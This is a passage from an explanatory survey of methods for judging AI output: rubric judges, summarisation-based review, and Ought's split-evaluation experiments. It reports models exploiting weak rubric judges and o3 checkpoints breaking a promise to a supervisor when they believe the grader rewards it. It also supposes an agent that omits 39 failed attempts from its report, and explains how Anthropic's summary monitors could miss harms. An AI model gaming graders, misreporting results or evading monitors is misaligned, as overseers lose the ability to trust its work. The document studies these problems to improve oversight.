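The checklist beat the overall grade on all four tests. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to garbled text in several scripts. With a checklist, it gave them about 95 and 0. The checklist clearly outperformed the reward model on FollowBench and InFoBench, which score answers by how many requirements they meet, but the reward model did better on the two tests of general quality.

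### What a model learns to exploit

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues had worked, looked for higher scores that did not reflect better answers. The researchers trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies regularly checked the answers against the same rubrics.

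Every 25 training steps, they calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited rubric items that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end, most of the new credit the model received was undeserved. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

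The wrongly credited items fall into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a requirement. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or stated without the required reason. In the rest, the answer made a related point or only touched on the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

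A sample rubric from Gunjal and colleagues shows how such mistakes can change which answer scores higher. The question involves a patient with severe acidosis, for whom a standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate. Giving all of it quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 units over the first four hours. Suppose one answer applies the formula and recommends all 780 units at once, while another recommends 150 units and briefly explains why.

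| Rubric item | Weight | 780 units at once | 150 units, with the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 3 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 3 | Yes | No |
| Notes severe acidosis that calls for caution | 2 | First half only | No |
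| Doesn't mention the risk of overcorrecting | −1 | Applies | Doesn't apply |

A strict judge gives the dangerous answer 7 points and the safe one 9, but a judge who accepts half-met items gives the dangerous answer 12. Even the strict judge's margin is narrow, because the rubric weights the formula as heavily as the dose and deducts only one point for ignoring the main danger.

Accurate marking doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those of the original model. They rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but rated the original's better on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 points lower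 for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while under 9% went to items that checked whether statements were true or penalised unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Longer answers earned more marks and also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues show that these changes occurred together, not that the weights caused them, and they ran each configuration only once. Their checkers were also AI models, which may share blind spots.

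### Learning what the grader wants

A model can learn to exploit a rubric without any notion of a grader, for example by writing longer answers because those earned more reward. It may also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in one training run.

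Ordinary behaviour can't settle the question, because a model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend act the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that required a file-editing tool, and made it promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

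| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The same trend appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

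This is one training run of an older model, mostly on short coding tasks, and the invented documents could have had side effects. But it is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency, which limits what better criteria can achieve. If developers add a criterion that rewards honesty, a model that is honest only when it expects a grader to check will earn the same marks as one that is honest anyway.

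### Proposed repairs

The fix with the clearest support is a better judge. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing the weak judge with a stronger one cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

Developers can add a general item to a checklist to cover qualities that the other items don't mention. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. They added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, for whether the response addressed the request directly, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone. Scoring this item requires judging the whole output, so the score will be only as good as the judge's overall impression.

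For rubrics that mostly reward additions, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest more items that penalise faults, but they didn't test this. When Gunjal and colleagues removed such items from their rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the items were too vague, because it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict which mistakes another model will make.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random rubric items at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. This should make it harder to exploit the wording of a particular item. Dropout seems less likely to help when nearly all the items reward adding material, since the remaining items will too. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training, and the two methods could be combined.

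Other methods aim to detect the problem so that developers can stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the model was to write them without it. As the model absorbs the rubric, seeing it makes less difference. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the three checkers' scores peaked, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising. Developers can therefore find a stopping point without paying for stronger judges. But the method measures only how well a model has absorbed the rubric. With the stronger judge, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, although checkers without the rubric preferred the original model.

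Researchers testing such alarms need to know when the exploitation began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a known bias in the judge so they can see when a model starts to exploit it. They use this to test an AI agent that searches training logs for the starting point. A planted bias is probably easier to find than the mixture of subtle biases in a real judge.

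Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their test during training, as a warning that the grader is rewarding something the developers didn't intend. In one model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In another such model, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2. The test needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a reassuring result on a new model could just mean that the invented documents had failed to change the model's beliefs.

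## Giving the judge a summary instead of the original

A judge who marks claims or rubric items can still search the output for whatever they need. Some material is too long for that, such as a novel or the logs of an AI agent that has worked for weeks. Developers can then use abstraction, which means giving the judge a description to read instead, usually written by an AI model. A description can also make unfamiliar material readable, for example by explaining a program in plain English.

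### Summarising a book in stages

OpenAI carried out the best-known experiment with this method. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole books, mostly novels. A person needed over 12 hours to read one and another hour to summarise it, and the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. The researchers therefore divided the job into a tree of small summaries:

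1. A program cuts the book into about 200 pieces of around 600 tokens, preferably at paragraph breaks.
2. The model summarises each piece in at most 128 tokens. It also sees as many summaries of earlier pieces as will fit, so that it knows the story so far.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises them in at most 192 tokens.
4. The program joins up to eight of the results at a time, and the model summarises those in at most 384 tokens. This repeats until one summary is left.

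Most books take four rounds, which reduce about 120,000 tokens to a few hundred.

People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries to train a reward model. Each small summary was a separate task with its own reward, so a poor summary of the whole book didn't lower the reward for the small summary where the mistake began.

Wu and colleagues showed people judging the higher levels only the summaries the model had been given, and told them to ignore the book. This made each judgement over 50 times faster than reading a book and summarising it. The researchers would have liked the judges to consult the original when a summary was confusing, but the models couldn't take in enough text to do the same, and consulting it would have made the judges' task harder.

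Training on the higher levels brought little benefit. Models trained only on the opening pieces of each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as models trained on the entire tree. One possible reason is distribution shift, because the inputs at higher levels are the model's own summaries, which change whenever the model does. Another is that the judging was probably least reliable near the top of the tree, since judges agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

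### What only readers of the whole book noticed

Wu and colleagues tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, but their average rating was well below that of human summaries.

Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single stage, so someone who checked only the stages would have overestimated the system. Small losses add up over repeated summarizing, so if each of four rounds keeps an important detail 80% of the time, the detail reaches the final summary only 41% of the time.

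Even a careful judge who saw only one piece of the text could not have caught some of the mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model had only the passage and wrote that he wanted "her hand in marriage", and a judge with the same passage would probably have agreed.

Wu and colleagues expect similar trouble with mysteries, where a clue looks trivial until the ending, and with feelings that build up through details too small to include in any chapter summary. Readers also found summaries that misattributed actions or left out main points. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

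The tree does make some errors easier to investigate. A person who doubts a fact in the final summary can often trace it down through the levels to the original passage, but this doesn't work for facts the summary left out.

### Are newer summaries more faithful?

Many current models can read an entire novel at once, which avoids the loss of context between pieces. But *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found frequent unsupported statements in book-length summaries by all six models it tested, including GPT-4o. Narrative sentences that weren't about any key fact were especially unreliable.

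When a text is still too long, bringing parts of the original back in helps. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, point out that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify invented details, because later stages have no source text to check them against. They tested ways of adding source text to the merging steps, using Llama 3.1 on court documents and novels of over 100,000 tokens. The method that most often performed best gave the model the summaries along with important sentences selected from the original as evidence. Replacing the summaries with source text produced larger gains on some automatic measures of faithfulness, but the summaries were important for covering the whole document. A judge could also benefit from seeing a summary together with the passages behind it.

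Testing a summariser on famous books may overstate its ability, because the model may already remember them. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that two models wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries written from the text were usually better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, the ones written from memory often were. Wu and colleagues changed many of the names in a Harry Potter book, and their model still turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort. A model can't remember an agent's new logs in this way, so developers should test summarisers on material that is just as new to the model.

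AI judges can compare a summary with a long original, but they miss many errors. *LongNovel* (2026) tested them on summaries of Chinese and English fiction, half of which contained errors such as a wrong name or a reversed cause. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Original of 16,000 tokens | Original of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 67% |
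| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 83% |
| Majority vote of all three | 82% | 82% |

Most of the models did worse on longer texts, although DeepSeek-v4-flash did not. The longest group has only 100 summaries, so each figure in the last column could be off by 7 to 9 points. Splitting the summary and checking each part against matching passages barely changed GPT-5.2's score at 100,000 tokens. It lowered the score of an older model, DeepSeek-v3, from 67% to 50%, because the summary passed only if every part did, so wrong rejections of individual parts added up.

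*LongNovel* tests for false statements, but in medicine, omissions may be more common. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden et al., 2026) collected doctors' comments on 147 AI summaries of patient records. The doctors reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary omitted that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the model had read. The tool used the original GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, so current tools should do better.

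False statements can still be serious. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) describes GPT-4 summaries that reversed an examination result or presented an interim plan as the final one. Human summaries have faults too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above a clinician's in 25 of 70 simulated cases. They found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the human ones.

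### Reviewing AI activity through summaries

Anthropic uses summaries to look for misuse of its models. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, which raised the problem of actions that look harmless individually but can be harmful together. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe a two-level monitoring system in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*.

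At the first level, a model condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used. At the second level, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on how that person uses Claude. The report covers possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a harm category, which determines the reports that people review.

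The model has a list of known harms and instructions to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. Those instructions led it to catch attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list. A classifier trained only on known harms could have missed them.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of first-level summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. The second-level reports are harder to evaluate because they contain broader inferences. When a reviewer agreed that a report showed a possible violation, they then read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable.

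However, this procedure is better at finding false alarms than missed harms. The reviewer opens the originals only if the report looks suspicious, so a report that wrongly makes them look innocent may never be checked against them. Grouping by user can also hide a scheme spread over several accounts, although Anthropic has another system, Clio, that looks for patterns across many users. And if the only sign of a click farm is that the clicks come exactly four seconds apart, the second level can't detect it unless the first recorded the timing.

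### Whoever writes the summary decides what the judge can notice

Suppose an AI agent spends a week trying to improve a training method. It tests 40 versions. One scores 84%, compared with 80% for the old method, and the other 39 do no better than the old method. The agent's summary describes only the successful version and gives both scores. Every sentence is true, so a judge who checks the claims one by one finds nothing wrong. But a judge who knew about the other 39 attempts would suspect that the successful one was lucky and ask for a new test.

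The agent may see failed attempts as clutter, as people often do, and leave them out of its summary without intending to deceive anyone. But if developers reward it based on the judge's verdict on its summaries, it will learn to leave out whatever lowers that verdict. A separate model should therefore write the summary, and that model's reward shouldn't depend on whether the judge approves the work.

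Even a separate summariser has to be told what matters. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some omissions in their study arose because the tool used the same instructions for every department, although emergency doctors and family doctors need different information. The summariser also reads whatever the agent wrote, which might include text designed to influence it. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions for its summariser secret to make such attacks harder.

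### Checking a summary

The most direct check is to compare some summaries with their originals. If 5% of an agent's summaries are misleading, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Random sampling is much worse at finding a particular omission. If the failed attempts are recorded on one page of a 1,000-page log, a reviewer who reads 20 random pages has only a 2% chance of seeing it. Reviewers should therefore also choose passages deliberately, including some that the summary doesn't mention.

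Another check is to write down what a reader must be able to learn from the summary. For the training method, the questions might be:

- How many versions did the agent try?
- How did it choose which one to report?
- Did it repeat the successful test?

One person or model answers a list of questions from the summary alone, another answers them from the original, and a third compares the answers. If the summary doesn't contain an answer, the judge at least knows what to look up. Developers should withhold some questions from the summariser, because if it knows them all, it could write a summary that answers every one and still leaves out other problems.

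A small test by Wu and colleagues shows how much a reasonable-looking summary can leave out. They took 100 questions about books and film scripts and found that only 10 could be answered correctly from their ordinary summaries. They then summarised the texts again for each question, telling the model at every stage to answer the question or summarise the relevant information, and the number rose to 29. They marked the answers themselves, and many of the questions seemed to be about the wrong text, so neither number is a good estimate of what the method can do. But the difference suggests that a summary's purpose strongly affects what it keeps.

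This is a reason to ask for a second summary with a different purpose. One model could describe what the agent achieved, and another could read the same logs, without seeing the first summary, and list reasons to distrust the result. The second model would be much more likely to mention the 39 failures. If the two accounts differ, the judge can check the original to find out why. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both models may overlook the same thing. A second summary also requires a model to read the whole log again.

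### Searching the original for omissions

These checks depend on someone thinking of the right question or purpose. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) tried to use past practice to learn what matters. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. For a new patient, their system picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one. Sentences the summary doesn't cover are possible omissions.

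For each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two doctors reviewed the system's top ten suggestions and the top ten from a method in which a language model judged the importance of every sentence. The doctors didn't know which method had produced which suggestions.

| Omissions per summary | OmitEHR | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one doctor | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both doctors | 2.84 | 0.68 |

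OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an important omission. Nobody searched the full records, so the study can't show how many omissions both methods missed. Lin and colleagues also gave the doctors a short AI-written explanation of each suggestion, which may have influenced them. For overseeing AI systems, the greater limitation is that the method learns from what people included in the past, and there is no such history for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

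Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test whether a summary depends on one chosen fact. They change that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measure how likely a language model finds the same summary before and after the change. If ℓ(S | X) is the average log-probability of each token of summary S given source X, and X′ is the altered source, the effect is

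Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

If the summary contains the fact, altering the source should make the summary less likely, so Δ should be large. If the summary omits the fact, Δ should be close to zero.

They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, where one summary in each pair included the fact and the other left it out. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random summary without its fact as more suspicious than a random one with it, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaging over several replacements gave scores between 0.76 and 0.83. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also affected Δ. With a single replacement, correcting for rewording lowered the scores from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. The method also needs someone to choose the fact first, so it could help to automate a list of questions but couldn't write one.

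### Condensing a body of research

A summary can also be scored by how well it lets someone else predict what is in the original. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute propose this for research by AI agents, which may produce far more papers than people can read. If an agent simply chose the most important papers, everything would depend on its choice, so they suggest having it write a few new research outputs that capture the lessons of the whole collection. They call these outputs a compactification. A separate agent reads only the compactification and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The more conclusions it predicts correctly, the higher the compactification scores, and developers could train the writing agent to raise that score.

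Reviewers would then have a small set of documents to check and fewer pieces of possibly correlated evidence to combine. The score also penalises some omissions automatically. For example, if the writer left out 39 failed experiments, the other agent would probably predict some of their results wrongly.

The proposal is one item in a list of research ideas and has no experiment behind it. The score would need a baseline, because an agent that already knows the field might predict 70 of 100 conclusions without reading anything. If it predicts 85 after reading the condensed version, only 15 points of its score reflect what the writer preserved. Developers would also have to give extra weight to rare but important conclusions, because the writer could leave out the one paper that reports a dangerous behaviour and the agent could still predict 99 of 100.

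A high score would show that the condensed version preserves the original conclusions, but not that they are true. If all the papers rely on the same faulty test, an excellent condensed version will lead the other agent to the same wrong conclusions. Human reviewers would be more likely to notice the fault in a few documents than in thousands, if the writer describes both the test and its results. Such a description raises the score only if it helps the other agent predict the conclusions.

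## Experiments with judges who see only one piece

Developers can split material into small pieces and show each of many judges only one, in its original words, instead of giving one judge a summary of everything. Ought spent 2018 and 2019 testing whether groups of people could work this way. In January 2020, it published its most detailed results as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

### One step of an argument per judge

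An expert read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and Ought treated the expert's judgment as the correct answer.

The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if the claim was false. The argument was a tree, with the claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. Another expert who had read the review tried to undermine each step with rebuttals, which also had to be quotations, such as a line showing that the first expert had taken something out of context.

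The judges never saw the full review. Some read a subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals and estimated the chance that the subclaim was true. Others read the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals and estimated the chance that the main claim was true if all the subclaims were. A judge who evaluated quotations read at most 400 characters, half of them rebuttals, from a review of perhaps 5,000.

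At least four people judged each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their estimates and failed the step if that value was below a chosen threshold. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at any threshold above 17.5%. One failed step was enough to reject the whole claim.

Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw the claim with no evidence, which showed how well they could guess. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations and rebuttals. The depth-2 version was the tree with subclaims. Ought built trees for 51 reviews and analysed the 49 that had enough judgements, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgements, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

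### Few false claims accepted, most true ones rejected

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. At each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims that the judges accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
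| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |

At depth 2, a claim that passed was probably true, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

These figures are also optimistic, because Ought chose the settings separately for each depth after seeing the data. The depth-2 setting was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest estimate, so any one judge could get a claim rejected by rating one step well below 23%. An average tree collected about 32 estimates. Three other settings that Ought reports for depth 2 gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%, and in two of them precision was only 60%. Ought had picked a threshold in advance based on earlier work,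 but the experiment had changed too much for it to be useful.

The results also don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1. Reliably telling 65% from 69% would take roughly 2,000 claims at each depth, and some depth-2 judges had slightly more text to read, which should have helped them. This gap is important because splitting can handle long and difficult material only if accuracy holds up as layers are added.

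The experiment also had no judges who read the whole review. A review of 5,000 characters takes about four minutes to read, so Ought could have given the entire text to some of the same judges. The results show that judging from pieces of evidence is better than judging from none, but without that comparison it's unclear how much accuracy the judges lost by not seeing the rest.

The pieces did help judges find the bad step in some false arguments. With no evidence, the median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when people had to choose, they were right on only 20 of 51. With depth-2 trees, nine false claims and one true claim had a step whose 25th-percentile estimate was below 25%.

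But the judges disagreed widely about the same step, and their average estimate was above 50% on most steps, even when the claim was false. Some true claims convinced everyone who judged them, but no false claim was as easy to recognize.

### How an accurate quotation supports a false claim

To understand the mistakes, Ought looked at the trees using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. At this setting, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

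One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said that the film becomes "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these words will reasonably think of teenagers. The reviewer meant adults who behave like children, and this is clear from other parts of the review, such as a mention that one activist has graduated from college. But the expert writing the rebuttals found it hard to condense these remarks into a short quotation.

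Ought describes the general pattern with probabilities. If S is the false claim, q is the quotation and t is the full text of the review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6

P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The quotation alone makes the claim more likely than not, but the whole review makes it very unlikely. A probability of 0.6 is odds of 3 to 2 in favour and 0.1 is 9 to 1 against, so the rest of the review has to reduce the odds by a factor of at least 13.5. Suppose it does this through four separate hints, each cutting the odds by a factor of about 1.9. A judge who reads all four ends up at about 10%. If the rebuttal has room for only one, the judge ends up at about 44%.

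A judge who answers 60% after reading only the quotation has made no mistake, because the quotation supports that answer. Better judges or more judges wouldn't fix the problem, since they would all read the same misleading words. In some cases, a quotation of 300 characters instead of 200 would have included the missing context, but in others that context was scattered through the review.

A more common problem was that judges overlooked missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of these established that the reviewer wanted people to see the political statement,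 although together they seemed to prove the claim. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutter could see the gap but could only answer with quotations from the review, which could not show that a subclaim was missing.

True claims failed for a different reason. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 false rejections. For example, one review spends a paragraph on the everyday unpleasantness that a decent woman named Ruth puts up with, such as looking after an old racist at a nursing home, getting stuck in traffic, and having a stranger in a bar spoil the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole gives a favourable impression of the film, but no single sentence does, so an expert who correctly claims that the reviewer liked the film has nothing short to quote.

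Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12, so the results partly measure how well people write such arguments. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, and they chose claims they thought depth-2 trees would support well. Some judges worked on several steps of the same tree, although Ought excluded those who said they had seen too much.

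Ought suggested letting rebutters make their own claims. A rebutter could then write "The activists are adults" and support it with the line about the graduate, or point out that the subclaims omit what pleased the reviewer about the film's spread. The judge would have to decide whether to believe these claims, so each would need its own quotations, rebuttals and judges. Ought hoped that larger trees would help with the paragraph about Ruth. It had not tried either remedy when it published.

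### Why the trees were so small

Ought limited its trees to two layers because earlier experiments with larger ones had rarely finished. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people, most from AI research organisations, worked together online. In all but one session, they answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by splitting them into subquestions. Each person usually had 90 seconds before handing over.

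A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. The sessions were too short for this, so the groups finished only a few questions. Ought believed its participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice. Overall, factored cognition seemed to Ought "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Ought also decided that it was better to limit how much people could read than to limit their time, because rushing made the work unnecessarily hard.

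In a parallel experiment, strangers took turns at mathematical programming puzzles. Each person worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next. People made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. The average puzzle received only about 70 minutes of work, and 15 puzzles received less than 50. Some of the players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, so the low success rate doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the work.

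*Solving math problems by relay* reports that the approach was less efficient than having one person do all the work. In the discussion below it, a former player describes opening a ten-page document and spending the entire turn reading. This player made the most progress when someone had left a clear job that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, but finding a bug often meant understanding both the puzzle and the code. The organiser replied that the results didn't show much about factored cognition.

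In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that if experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild those answers from tiny steps. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku, and developers can train a model on verdicts about which answer is better.

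The new experiments used album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between two answers to a question about a review, one from an honest expert and one from a malicious expert. Both experts had read the review, and the judge could ask them up to six questions. Each of these questions was settled in the same way, with new answers from both experts and a new judge, until a judge could decide without asking anything. The experts could mislead the judge but couldn't invent quotations.

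Ought expected players to discover good strategies through practice, but many of the strategies they found worked only for this game or for music reviews. Ordinary mistakes could also let the malicious expert win, so several people had to do each piece of work and vote. The trees were still too large. One grew to 42 subquestions and 195 separate assignments for 22 people, and had not produced a verdict after more than two months.

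Ought then had the two experts agree to pursue only one branch of each tree and concede the rest. It acknowledged it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably, and planned to have its own staff devise strategies and test them on very small trees first. The experiment with film reviews followed a few months later.

### Language models take over the pieces

After that experiment, Ought moved on to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Language models had become good enough to do the small pieces of work, so Ought no longer needed to recruit dozens of people.

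Splitting helped early models with tasks they couldn't do in one go. EleutherAI, a research group, asked GPT-3 to work out nested arithmetic expressions. With one level of nesting, the model was right 15% of the time when it answered directly and 66% when it wrote out the steps. With three levels, the figures were 1.6% and 17%. Errors accumulated as the model wrote out the steps, and the share of wrong steps rose from 34% to 80%. When the task branched and the model handled each part in a separate request, accuracy fell from 22% at one level to below 1% at three.

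*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved such programs. A developer starts with a simple way of splitting a task, tries it on questions with known answers, and traces each wrong answer to the step that caused it. They then split or rewrite that step and test again. Elicit's original program picked the paragraph that looked most relevant in a paper and asked a model to answer using only that paragraph.

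| Task | Original program | Improved program |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Reporting how well patients kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Not all of these gains come from splitting. In 80% of the original program's errors on the question about patients, the model's answer was that the paper gave no information, although it did. In all 51 of these cases, the paragraph the model was shown lacked the answer, so its response was correct for that piece, as with Ought's judges and the quotations about activists. Much of the improvement came from showing the model several paragraphs and examples of good answers, so part of the solution was to make the pieces larger.

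Reppert and colleagues also tried adding context to each paragraph in square brackets. With the additions, the program's accuracy rose from 55% to 65% at listing a paper's experiments, but fell from 78% to 75% at listing the groups of patients and from 61% to 54% at reporting how well patients kept to the treatment. All three changes could be due to chance. The extra text sometimes made clear which experiment a paragraph was about, and sometimes only distracted the model.

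Putting as much of a paper as possible into one request gave 30% on the placebo descriptions, less than half the improved program's score. But the model, text-davinci-002, is long obsolete. Current models can easily read a whole paper, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether splitting would help them.

*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) came closer to testing separate judges. In its method, a model checks each claim in a summary against the source in a separate request. The model behind ChatGPT at the time detected 71.2% of summaries with invented details when it used separate requests, and 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in a single request. Both versions split the summary into claims, so the difference comes from checking the claims separately. GPT-4 scored 76.2% with separate requests and 75.5% when it reasoned step by step about the whole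 summary. That gap could be due to chance, and it fits the pattern in fact-checking, where splitting tends to help weak judges more than strong ones.

Separate checks also helped correct mistakes. When GPT-4 tried to find and fix errors in its own summaries in the ordinary way, the number of detected errors went up. When it received a separate critique of each faulty sentence, the number fell from 1.26 per summary to 0.69. The critiques and the error counts came from the same method, so some of this improvement may not be real. George and Stuhlmüller checked about a hundred verdicts by hand and agreed with only 66% of those in which GPT-4 had reported an unsupported claim. People without specialist knowledge did poorly at the same job, with only 38% agreement on which claims lacked support.

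### When hiding the context helps

Judges often read a model's written reasoning to decide whether to trust its answer. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful if, for example, a model gives an answer because it matches the user's opinion but writes a plausible argument that never mentions that opinion.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), tested whether splitting makes reasoning more faithful. One of their examples is whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon dog, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model breaks this into subquestions:

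- What kind of animal is Scooby-Doo?
- How big is an average Great Dane?
- How big is an average kangaroo's pouch?

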